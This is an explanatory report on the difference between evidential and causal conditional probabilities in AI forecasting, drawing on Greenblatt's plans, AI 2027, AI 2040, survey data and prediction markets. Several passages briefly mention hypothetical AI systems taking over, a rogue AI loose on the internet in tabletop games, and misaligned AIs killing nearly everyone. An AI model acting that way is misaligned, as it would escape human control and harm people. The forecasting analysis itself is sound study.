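The "do" is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention. The formulas differ only in the last factor. People often call the first kind of probability evidential and the second causal. This report's earlier conditional probabilities, including every transition probability, are evidential.

A third quantity is the risk that worlds with a slowdown would have faced without it. Since 86% of these worlds had alarming evidence, that risk is 0.857 × 40% + 0.143 × 5% = 35%. The slowdowns cut it to 17.4%, a bigger reduction than imposing them everywhere would achieve on average, because developers in this example tend to slow down when it does the most good.

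### When the two readings coincide

If developers had a 35% chance of slowing down whether or not the evidence appeared, the risk would be 11% given a slowdown and 22.5% given none, the same as the causal figures. The readings also coincide if the evidence is a false alarm that affects developers' behaviour but is unrelated to the danger, or once everyone knows whether the evidence has appeared. If alarming evidence has appeared, the risk is 20% with a slowdown and 40% without one, whether developers choose the slowdown or a government imposes it. All of this assumes that nothing else affects both the chance of a slowdown and the danger.

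Scenario writers therefore have a reason to put a scenario's causes before the scenario itself in the tree. A tree that branches first on the evidence and then on the slowdown is enough to calculate both kinds of figure, but a tree that starts with "slowdown or no slowdown" contains only the 17.4% and the 15.8%, which aren't enough to calculate the other two.

A forecaster can check whether her number is the chance given a scenario or the effect of bringing it about by imagining that a coin toss, rather than politics, decided whether the scenario happened. If that would change her number, the number was evidential, meaning that it relied on what the scenario would indicate about the politics behind it.

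Even the causal probability depends on how the slowdown is brought about. The 2% risk applies to worlds where developers slowed down voluntarily without any alarming evidence. If a government forced them to slow down, more of them might cheat, and the risk could be higher than 2%. A forecaster who gives a causal probability for "imposing a slowdown" therefore needs to say who imposes it and how.

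### Greenblatt's five plans

Estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raise this problem. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five futures in descending order of political will to prevent an AI takeover. In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years of careful development. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years of lead time for safety work. In Plan C, the leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on safety. In Plan D, a small team inside a company works on safety with a limited share of the computing power. In Plan E, almost nobody tries. Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of takeover range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E.

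The overall risk is the average of the five risks, weighted by how likely each plan is. Without the weights, a reader can infer only that the overall risk is between 7% and 75%, the lowest and highest of the five.

The risk is 68 percentage points lower under Plan A than under Plan E, but moving the world from Plan E to Plan A might cut the risk by more or less than that, because the plan may not be the only cause of the difference. Political will may come from alarming evidence, as in the example above. Plan A worlds would then be those where alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) has turned out to be hard, and the 68 points would understate the effect of the plan. But political will may also come from competent governments and careful companies, which would lower the risk under any plan, and the 68 points would then overstate the effect.

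The second kind of bias can be just as large. Suppose careful and careless governments are equally likely, and a careful one has a 60% chance of bringing about a slowdown while a careless one has a 10% chance. Under a careful government, the risk is 5% with a slowdown and 10% without. Under a careless one, it is 30% with a slowdown and 40% without. The risk is then 8.6% given a slowdown and 30.8% given none, a gap of 22 points. But imposing a slowdown whichever government is in power would make the risk 17.5%, and preventing one would make it 25%, so the slowdown itself lowers the risk by only 7.5 points.

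Greenblatt defines the plans partly by the amount of will available, which makes the causal reading even harder to specify because a president or a company cannot simply choose that amount. A more useful causal question is how a particular action, such as doubling the safety team, would affect the risk if the amount of will stayed fixed.

### A recommendation and its odds

In July 2026, AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the AI 2027 forecast, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down AI development and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Its authors, who include Greenblatt, call this Plan A too. They present it as a recommendation, not a prediction, although they think it is plausible enough to aim for.

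The scenario is close to an intervention written as a story. It sets America's choices and then predicts how everyone else responds. Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while its rivals have to behave believably. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, says in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that everything in the scenario is a prediction except the key recommendations.

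In practice, the scenario's recommendations are hard to separate from its predictions. In the scenario, the US government pays its citizens a large dividend from AI wealth and pays foreigners much less. Kokotajlo says that the dividend is a recommendation but the low payments to foreigners are a prediction of what politicians would do. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped critique the drafts, objected that readers can't easily tell what to aim for from what is there for realism. This matters because a causal forecast must specify what is being set. If America is assumed to decide wisely on everything for a decade after the deal, the scenario is little guide to what would happen under a president who signs the deal and then governs as presidents usually do.

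The authors have also estimated how likely their plan and the alternatives are. Hamamoto (2026) reports the figures in *What Is AI 2040?*, from a supplement by Eli Lifland, one of the authors. The odds are ranges of five authors' estimates. The takeover risks are Lifland's own median estimates, which assume that each plan is attempted from early 2029.

| Plan | Chance that it happens | Risk of AI takeover if attempted |
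|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown agreed with China | 3–15% | 28% |
| B: sabotage China's AI projects and spend the lead on safety | 8–15% | 50% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 8–25% | 55% |
| C: the leading lab spends some of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 60% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 75% |

All five authors consider Plan D the most likely and rank Plan A last or nearly last. The supplement counts Plan S, an indefinite halt to frontier development, under "other" instead of giving it its own row. The authors say Plan S might be better than Plan A, but they prefer Plan A, mainly because they expect a shutdown agreement to collapse eventually. The summary of the Kokotajlo interview gives a somewhat higher chance, 5 to 20%, but for the broader scenario "Plan A (or something like it)". It also gives a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A.

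The authors also disagree widely about the risks. Hamamoto reports that their estimates for Plan C range from about 20% (Greenblatt) to about 70% (Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, the lead author). They can agree on what a scenario is and still give very different conditional probabilities.

These figures give a range for the overall risk, though not an exact value. Lifland gives Plan D a 25% chance, and his odds for the other plans must lie within the ranges in the table. If we leave aside the worlds under "other" and treat his medians as probabilities, the average risk across the five plans is between 56% and 63%.

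But this average may mix evidential and causal risks. The law of total probability requires evidential risks, and "if attempted from early 2029" sounds causal. In the reversal example, the overall risk is 0.35 × 17.4% + 0.65 × 15.8% = 16.4%. Using the causal risks in the same formula incorrectly gives 0.35 × 11% + 0.65 × 22.5% = 18.5%. The error is small in that example, but it would be larger if people were better at slowing down when it matters.

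The AI Futures Project has played about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people take the roles of governments, companies and AIs, and the results illustrate the difference between the two readings. Most of the games start a few months before AI automates AI research and let the players do what they like. Kokotajlo says about four of them ended with an international agreement to shut AI down and rebuild it slowly. In those games, the players made the agreement because a rogue AI was loose on the internet, so the worlds with an agreement were already in serious trouble before it was made.

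In about ten other games, the organisers stipulated at the start that the US and China had informally agreed to something like Plan A. Those games went much better on average. This setup is much closer to an intervention, because the agreement came from the organisers rather than from a disaster.

The evidence is still weak because there were only ten games, the organisers don't seem to have assigned the starting points at random, and in some games the person playing the AIs decides whether they are aligned, which can settle the outcome. Some Plan A games also went badly. In one, governments limited computing power without making research transparent, so alignment research made little progress. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. In another, the AIs were aligned, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader.

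### Why an improbable scenario can matter

Suppose that Plan A has a 5% chance of happening and that the risk of takeover under it is 70%, not the 28% Lifland estimates. Correcting this error raises the estimated overall risk by only 0.05 × 42 = 2.1 percentage points, which matters little to a forecaster who wants only the overall risk. The error matters much more to a president choosing between Plan A and Plan D, because correcting it shrinks the benefit of Plan A from 47 points to 5.

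The same goes for people trying to influence the president. If a campaign moves one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A, and Lifland's figures are causal, it lowers the overall risk by 0.01 × 47 = 0.47 points. With the corrected figure, the reduction is 0.05 points, about a ninth as much. This calculation doesn't depend on how likely Plan A was to begin with, though that may affect how hard it is to move the probability.

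A plan's probability matters to people who want to make that plan safer. If Plan D has a 30% chance of happening, a technique that cuts the risk under it by 5 points lowers overall risk by 1.5 points. The same improvement under Plan A, which has a 5% chance, lowers overall risk by 0.25 points. This fits Greenblatt's 2025 conclusion that safety work should concentrate on Plans C and D, and it doesn't conflict with his support for AI 2040's Plan A. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that Plan A isn't likely to happen but is worth pushing for, partly because incomplete versions would still help.

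The reason a scenario is improbable also matters. If Plan A is unlikely only because American leaders don't want it, a president who rejected it for being unlikely would be reasoning in a circle. But if it is unlikely because China would refuse or because inspections wouldn't work, trying it may not achieve much. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz also quotes, first thought that too many improbable things had to go right, then decided that this reflected how hard the problem is. Both can be true, and the president needs to know how many of those things are outside her control.

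She therefore needs the risk given that she proposes the deal, which includes the worlds where it falls through. If China has a 50% chance of accepting, and the fallback is Plan C, Lifland's figures give 0.5 × 28% + 0.5 × 60% = 44%. That is much higher than the 28% if China accepts, but much lower than the 75% for racing. The chance of acceptance depends partly on her. In the AI 2040 branches where talks fail, they fail because the US won't let China verify American compliance.

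An attempt at one plan can also lead to another. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks alignment is far harder than the authors do, doubts that Plan A would work as written. But he thinks attempting it could produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S. If a forecaster counts those cases under Plan S, the estimate for Plan A leaves out part of what attempting it would achieve.

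Conditional forecasts are already hard to score, and the authors give an 85 to 97% chance that Plan A's condition never occurs. Rounding also causes larger errors here. With a 3% chance of Plan A and a 28% risk if it happens, the chance of both is 0.84%, and rounding that to 1% would imply a risk of 33%.

A world where something improbable has happened may also differ from today's in other ways. The US and China would probably not sign such a deal in the political climate of 2026, so a forecaster has to imagine what changed. A war scare, a rogue AI and patient diplomacy would each lead to a different version of Plan A, with a different risk.

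People can still check parts of the chain. Governments can find out before any deal whether inspectors could detect secret training runs, since that is an engineering question. Past nuclear agreements also provide evidence about how long such deals last. Alexander points out that the START and New START treaties held for decades before Russia and the US let the last one lapse in 2026, while the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. He argues from this that Plan A must achieve its aims within a decade or two. Evidence about one link can rule out some values for the conditional probability, though it doesn't test all of it.

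### Conditional markets as guides to decisions

Some economists and bloggers want to get such conditional probabilities from prediction markets. In a conditional market, a contract might pay $1 if a loss of control follows a slowdown, and refund traders if there is no slowdown. A second market does the same for worlds without a slowdown. Under "futarchy", a system of government that the economist Robin Hanson proposed, the authorities would adopt whichever policy market prices indicate will have better results.

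In the reversal example, the contracts would trade at about 17 cents with a slowdown and 16 cents without. A government that chose the option with the lower price would refuse to slow down, which would make everyone less safe. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection, arguing that the prices are evidential probabilities and that people who want to choose by consequences need causal ones. The blogger Dynomight made the argument again in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, complaining that people act as if markets could produce causal relationships with almost no effort.

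Defenders reply that the problem disappears if market prices alone determine whether there is a slowdown, because the reversal arises from developers responding to alarming evidence. Under that rule, the contracts should trade at 11 and 22.5 cents if traders know nothing about the evidence, and at 20 and 40 cents if they learn that it has appeared. The government correctly slows development in both cases.

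This reply answers the simple version of the objection, but not a subtler one in which prices carry information. Suppose a government can choose a cautious policy with a 60% chance of success or a bold one that is either certain to succeed (55% likely) or certain to fail (45% likely). Each policy has a contract that pays $1 if the policy is chosen and succeeds, and the government chooses the policy whose contract has the higher price. A trader thinks there is a 50% chance that others will find out which kind of bold policy it is before trading closes. If they find out that it will fail, the price of its contract will collapse, the government will choose the cautious policy, and she will get back what she paid for the bold contract.

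Her contract on the bold policy therefore counts only if the policy succeeds or nobody finds out. The chance of success given that the government adopts it is 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.5 × 0.45) = 71%, so she should pay up to 71 cents for it and only 60 cents for the cautious one. If everyone reasons this way and nobody finds out, the government adopts the bold policy even though it is less likely to work.

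Defenders can respond that the government needs only the right ranking, not accurate prices. They can also point out that if traders notice just before closing that nobody has found anything out, the price of the bold policy should fall to 55 cents, which would correct the ranking. In a real market, that depends on how quickly prices reflect private information. I don't think anyone could count on it for a decision that a government makes once.

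Randomising the decision would solve the problem. The government could announce that there is a small probability it will decide by lottery, and that trades will count only if it does. Whether a slowdown happens in those cases has nothing to do with the evidence or the prices, so the prices would reflect the effect of a slowdown. However, traders would tie up their money for a small chance that their trades count. If that chance were 0.1%, they would need stakes about 1,000 times as large for the same expected profit. One proposed remedy is to run 1,000 markets on different questions, pick one at random to count, and let traders use the same money in all of them. That could work for a company with many small decisions, but no government would let a lottery decide whether to sign a treaty with China.

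The alternative is to ask about the causes separately, with one pair of markets for worlds with alarming evidence and another for worlds without. Ten yes-or-no background facts would require 2¹⁰ pairs, or 2,048 markets, most of them about combinations too unlikely to attract many traders. The prices would still be evidential if the list left out an important common cause, such as how competent the government is.

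## How published AI forecasts state the two probabilities

Published AI forecasts seldom include a full table of transition probabilities like the one in the four-scenario example. More often, forecasters describe a single scenario, give the probabilities of a few scenarios at one date, or multiply a long chain of conditional probabilities into one number. Readers can sometimes work out the missing probabilities, but they often need an assumption the forecaster never made.

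### AI 2027

AI 2027, which Kokotajlo and Lifland published with three colleagues in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain as it automates its own research and builds superintelligence. Late in the story, the company finds evidence that its AI is misaligned, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone, while in the other, the company slows down and humans stay in control.

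AI 2027 gives no probability for either of its endings. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they were aiming for a good outcome when they wrote the slowdown ending, and found this hard from such a bad starting point, so that ending isn't quite a forecast. It describes one way a slowdown could go well, which may be far from the most likely way for a slowdown to go.

The path up to the split has no stated probability either, though Lifland has given a rough upper limit. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he says the team chose what seemed most likely on the big questions and then had to fill in details it knew were individually unlikely. For example, the AIs in the story come to value things that are useful for almost any goal as ends in themselves. Lifland recalls giving this perhaps 10% or 20%. The story as written therefore has at most a 20% chance, and probably far less.

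The year in the title is the mode, the single most likely year. Kokotajlo and Lifland add in a footnote that their median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was somewhat later. The median is the date by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of having arrived, and it can be years away from the mode. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 16% in 2028, 12% in 2029, and smaller chances in each later year. Her mode is 2027, but her median is in 2029, because the total is only 25% by the end of 2027 and doesn't pass 50% until two years later.

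In January 2026, several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Independent, wrongly compared AI Futures Project's old mode with a new median or with the output of a new model, according to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, but a reader who started from the old mode of 2027 would have thought his forecast had moved by almost four years. Lifland's median had moved from 2031 to January 2035. The group accepts some of the blame because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

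A scenario built from the most likely next step at each point can also reach its endpoint too early. Suppose AI has to pass through three stages, and each takes one year with 50% probability, two years with 30% and three years with 20%, independently of the others. The most likely path takes one year per stage, for a total of three years, and has a probability of 12.5%. But the most likely total is five years, with a probability of 28.5%, because six different paths add up to five years and only one adds up to three. AI Futures Project defines its modal year as the most likely year of arrival, which avoids this problem for the date itself, but the problem can still affect a story that takes the most likely step each time.

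### Arrival and takeoff

AI 2027's forecast of the "takeoff", the stretch from automated coding to superintelligence, is conditional. It assumes that superhuman AI coders arrive in March 2027 and estimates how fast research would speed up from there. At one stage in the scenario, AIs quadruple the rate of algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this would roughly double the overall rate of AI progress, because about half of past progress came from more computing power.

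A takeoff forecast conditional on superhuman coders arriving in March 2027 covers only one starting point. To calculate the marginal probability of superintelligence by 2030, a reader would need the chance that superhuman coders arrive in each month before 2030 and a takeoff forecast for each of those months. A takeoff that starts in 2029 could be faster than one that starts in 2027 because there would be more chips, or slower because governments would have had two more years to regulate.

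METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked for this kind of conditional probability directly in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. It asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions) to suppose that AI matches top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, and to estimate, among other things, how likely AI progress is to then become more than three times as fast. The answer would be close to a transition probability.

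A forecaster can change her mind about arrival and takeoff separately. Suppose she gives superhuman coders a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and superintelligence a 60% chance of following within a year if they do. Later she changes these to 20% and 90%. The chance of both stays at 18%, so someone who followed only that figure would miss that she now thinks the coders are less likely to arrive by then, but that superintelligence is much more likely to follow within a year if they do.

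In the AI Futures Project's January 2026 update, Lifland's median date for an "Automated Coder" was about a year and a half later than the group's model gave. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. But his median for "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, was a year and a half earlier than the model's. He thought the model's takeoff was too slow because it left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. The gap between his two medians was therefore about three years shorter than the model's.

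The April update mostly changed the forecast arrival dates. Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, largely because AI was improving at long coding tasks faster than they had expected. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the expected gap between the two milestones stayed roughly the same.

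In August, Lifland's median date for the Automated Coder was January 2030, Kokotajlo's was November 2027 and Halstead's was January 2029 (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They described their timelines as slightly sooner overall than before, but they also changed their model so that a software improvement takes effect only after a training run, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

Even two medians don't determine how long a takeoff lasts. Suppose the Automated Coder is equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2030 or 2032, and TED-AI is equally likely to arrive in 2030, 2032 or 2034. The medians are 2030 and 2032. TED-AI might always follow the Automated Coder by two years. Or TED-AI might arrive only in 2034 if the Automated Coder arrives in 2028, but in the same year if the Automated Coder arrives in 2030 or 2032. Both cases have the same medians, but in the second the takeoff usually lasts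 less than a year.

### The November 2026 update

By November the group was more alarmed. METR had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the AI 2027 story. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning one that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without, will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also give TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

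Since TED-AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually everything, it would normally count as a superhuman AI researcher too. A forecaster who gives the researcher a 70% chance of arriving before 2028 and TED-AI a 50% chance is therefore giving TED-AI a conditional probability of 50 / 70, or about 71%, of arriving before 2028 if the researcher does.

This changed the takeoff forecast as well as the arrival date, because METR had estimated how much AI already speeds up AI research. One of the group's methods kept only its model's simulated futures that matched this speed-up, which is the same as deleting the other paths from a scenario tree. In the remaining futures, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

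But in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the group's, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. When something so improbable happens, it is also evidence that the model is wrong, and the least likely paths of a faulty model are a doubtful basis for a forecast. The February date therefore deserves less weight than the simpler extrapolations. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge the problem and list several possible faults in the model, but do not firmly conclude which one is responsible.

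The group's arrival dates are also conditional on nobody deliberately slowing down. It clarified in August that its timelines assume developers go as fast as is technically feasible. Suppose a superhuman researcher has a 55% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 20%. The marginal probability of arrival in 2027 is then 0.80 × 55% + 0.20 × 10% = 46%. Under the same beliefs about the technology, arrival that year is likely if nobody slows down but slightly unlikely overall.

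In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and presents this as a disagreement with the group. It probably is one, but if his figure includes the chance of a slowdown and theirs doesn't, they could agree completely about what happens without a slowdown.

### The Map of AI Futures

The Map of AI Futures, an interactive flowchart, shows both conditional and marginal probabilities. Its boxes represent questions about how AI develops, intermediate states, and good, ambiguous or existentially bad outcomes. The user sets a slider for each question to say how likely each answer is if the world reaches that question. These conditional probabilities appear on the arrows. Each box shows its marginal probability, the total probability of reaching it, which the program recalculates whenever a slider moves.

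Clicking on a box makes it the new starting point. Its probability becomes 100%, and the probabilities after it are recalculated as if the world had already reached that point. This is the same operation as updating the four-scenario forecast after a year has passed, and the user doesn't have to do any algebra.

The number in each box is the chance of *ever* reaching that state, with no date attached, so the map doesn't give the chance of being in that state in 2030. Only the chances of the final outcomes have to add up to 100%, since a world can pass through several other boxes before reaching its final outcome.

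One early user set the sliders and got an 8.9% chance of extinction, a 1.1% chance of a good outcome, and about 90% for everything in between. The user's direct estimates, in the same order, were 10%, 88% and 2%. The two sets nearly agree on extinction but differ by a factor of 80 on a good outcome. The user suspected that the map lacked some important paths, but the slider settings or direct estimates could also have been wrong, or the user might have defined a good outcome differently from the map. Someone who had produced only one set of numbers wouldn't have noticed the discrepancy.

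Merged boxes cause a subtler problem, because several arrows in a flowchart can lead into one question that has a single slider. Suppose the question is whether humans keep control of advanced AI, and the world has a 30% chance of reaching it through a race and a 20% chance through a slowdown. If the user thinks the chance of keeping control is 40% after a race and 80% after a slowdown, the slider should be at the weighted average, (0.30 × 40% + 0.20 × 80%) / 0.50 = 56%.

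Like the averaged transitions for slowdowns, this slider gives the correct total, a 28% chance of reaching the question and keeping control. But if the user clicks on the box for the race, it gives 56% when the correct figure is 40%. The slider can also go out of date. Suppose the user decides that a race is more likely and moves an earlier slider, so that the two routes have chances of 45% and 5%. The correct average falls to 44%, but this slider stays at 56% unless the user moves it too. The map then shows a 28% chance of keeping control, when the user's beliefs imply 22%.

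The simplest fix is to give the question a separate slider for each route. The project's code is open, so anyone can do this. But doing it for every question would turn the map back into a full tree, with far too many sliders.

### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

Karger and colleagues come closest to asking for everything a reader needs. In a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026, they asked how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress are by 2030, what would happen to the US economy in each case, and what will happen to it without assuming any one case.

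The table gives the size of each sample, the average weights on the scenarios, and the median forecasts of yearly growth in gross domestic product (GDP) for 2045–2049:

| Group | People | Slow | Moderate or rapid | Growth overall | Growth if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 39% | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 52 | 38% | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
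| Superforecasters | 38 | 45% | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 401 | 41% | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario alone a probability of 12.6%, the public gave it 18.1%, and economists gave it 14%. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147, about 3%, finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. They reweighted the economists' responses by experience and continent to match the people they had invited, but that can't correct for other traits that make someone willing to spend a day on forecasts.

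Readers also need the figures for slow and moderate progress to check whether the economists' scenarios add up to their overall forecast. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* gives these figures for growth, and InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* gives them for labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

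| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted average | Stated overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | | |
| GDP growth, late 2040s | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 57.6% | 58.3% |

The growth forecasts agree almost exactly. The participation forecasts differ by 0.7 percentage points, and leaving out the rapid scenario would bring the average only to 58.0%. Both stated forecasts are closer to the slow scenario than the weights imply.

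The economists' forecasts can still be consistent, because they are medians, and the law of total probability carries over to averages but not to medians. A forecaster who gives an 86% chance to growth of exactly 2% and a 14% chance to growth of exactly 10% has an average of 3.1% but a median of 2%, and the median would be 2% whatever the growth rate in the second case.

Taking medians across people causes a further mismatch. Suppose three coherent economists put the chance of rapid progress at 10%, 50% and 90%. They all expect 2% growth without rapid progress, and 10%, 3% and 4% respectively with it. Their overall forecasts are 2.8%, 2.5% and 3.8%, so the median is 2.8%. But combining the average probability of 50% with the median growth forecasts of 2% and 4% gives 3.0%. Karger and colleagues also checked each person's answers for consistency and asked people to revise any that clashed,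 so medians are a more likely explanation for the gap than incoherence.

Karger and colleagues point out an apparent tension in the survey, where economists expect a good deal of AI progress but forecast growth close to its recent trend. Recombining the economists' answers gives a weighted average of only 2.6%, so the modest overall forecast follows from their other answers. The more puzzling forecast is just 3.5% growth in a world where AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks. In their written reasons, the economists mostly cite the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, along with ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of chips and power.

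Economists also disagree more about the effects of capable AI than about how soon it will arrive. Karger and colleagues split the variation in long-run forecasts into these two parts and found that differences over the economic effects account for most of it, whereas the economist Tom Cunningham had argued that people mostly agree about the economics and differ about capabilities. In the rapid scenario, the economists' typical 80% range for growth in the late 2040s runs from 1% to 7%. A survey of overall forecasts alone would have missed this disagreement, because those forecasts cluster around 2.5%.

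Participation falls by 7 points from its early-2026 level in the rapid scenario and by 2.8 points in the slow one. Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point difference, around 10 million jobs, to AI. But they add that the difference is not a purely causal effect, because worlds with rapid AI progress probably differ from the rest in other ways too.

A forecast of how experts will answer a survey can be mistaken for a scenario's probability. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of experts for the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked the experts what percentage of the panel would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of the world at the end of 2030. As Bouchard pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, the report then treated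 the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. In the corrected wording given by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the average expert thinks that 23% of the panel will choose rapid and 28% will choose slow.

The difference is large in extreme cases. Suppose two forecasters both answer 23% for rapid. One might be certain that the panel will split 28/49/23 between slow, moderate and rapid, so that rapid has no chance of being the most popular answer. The other might think there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose rapid and a 77% chance that nobody will, so that rapid has a 23% chance of being the most popular. In the 2026 survey, economists were asked for probabilities instead, which makes its weights much easier to use.

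Both surveys tied their scenarios to 2030. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reported that LEAP had also begun asking when the rapid scenario would arrive. A full distribution of arrival dates is more useful than a single figure for 2030 because it gives the chance that the scenario will have arrived by any given year.

Applying these weights to scenarios that come without any can give a result that conflicts with the economists' own growth forecast. Korinek and colleagues model three such scenarios. Growth in the year to 2030 is 2.4% with modest change, 5.4% with substantial change and 15.4% with extreme change, according to Qazinform's *AI could boost U.S. GDP by up to 32% by 2030*. Averaging these rates using the economists' weights gives 5.6%, more than twice the growth the economists forecast.

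That calculation is invalid because the two scenarios differ. The survey's rapid scenario describes what AI *can* do in 2030 and allows that regulation or inertia may delay its use. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI already performs almost half of today's cognitive work. Someone could give the first a 14% chance and the second a 1% chance without contradiction.

### A chain of ten conditions

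Other forecasters list everything that has to happen for one outcome and multiply the probabilities, instead of using alternative scenarios. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, entered such a forecast in a contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy. By "transformative AGI" they mean AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and has been deployed at scale by 2043. The contest's judges had put the probability of AGI by that date at roughly 10% to 45%.

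Each figure in the second column is the chance of a step given that all the earlier ones have succeeded:

| Step | Chance | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| A massive expansion of chip and power production | 46% | 1.1% |
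| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| No derailment by AI-caused delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% | 0.40% |

The 16% for running costs lowers the overall estimate the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain, give or take a factor of 10,000. They estimate that computer hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain, and expect it to improve by at most a factor of 100 within 15 years. On those figures, AGI is affordable by 2043 only if it needs far less computation than a brain.

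They admit that a framework with ten multiplied probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". The ten steps would need a geometric mean of about 79% to reach even 10% overall, and theirs have a geometric mean of about 58%. The result surprised them and was much lower than their intuition. That intuition was a direct judgement of the marginal probability, and they trusted the chain over it.

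### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky has argued that people can make almost anything look improbable in this way, and calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". He says people don't raise the chance of later steps enough after assuming that the earlier ones succeeded, hesitate to give any step a chance close to 100% even when it deserves one, and leave out other routes to the same result. A well-known example is Nate Silver's 2015 estimate, based on six stages at 50% each, that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump won the next year.

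A chain of three steps shows the first mistake. Suppose each step is 50% likely on its own. A forecaster who treats them as independent gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. But suppose the second step has an 80% chance if the first succeeds, and the third has a 90% chance if the first two succeed. The chance of all three is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 36%, nearly three times as high.

Both sets of numbers fit the same three marginals. The second step needs only a 20% chance when the first fails for its overall probability to be 50%. The third needs a chance of about 23% when at least one of the first two fails. The forecaster's three 50% figures are correct, but she has used them in place of conditional probabilities. With ten such steps, the chance that all succeed is 0.1% if they are independent, and 19.4% if every step after the first has a 90% chance given the earlier successes.

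Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection, and they say that some of their conditional figures differ a lot from their unconditional ones. The 46% is well above what they would give without the condition, because a world on the way to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster. Conditioning also lowers some of their figures. They think AGI would make war and regulation more likely, since rival countries could feel threatened and workers could fear for their jobs. The product of the conditional probabilities can therefore be lower than the product of the unconditional ones.

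They also deny that they left out other routes. Their steps are generic, so any algorithm that works satisfies the first step. They commit firmly to only one technical assumption, that AGI in 2043 will run on semiconductor transistors from expensive factories, and they defend it at length. This reply is reasonable because the usual mistake is to describe one route and forget the rest.

Chains can also be defended more generally, because multiplying conditional probabilities is exact however many steps there are. A critic who rejects the answer therefore has to reject at least one of the numbers, and calling the method a fallacy doesn't identify which. Breaking an outcome into steps can also correct the opposite error of judging a whole story likely because each of its ten details is plausible.

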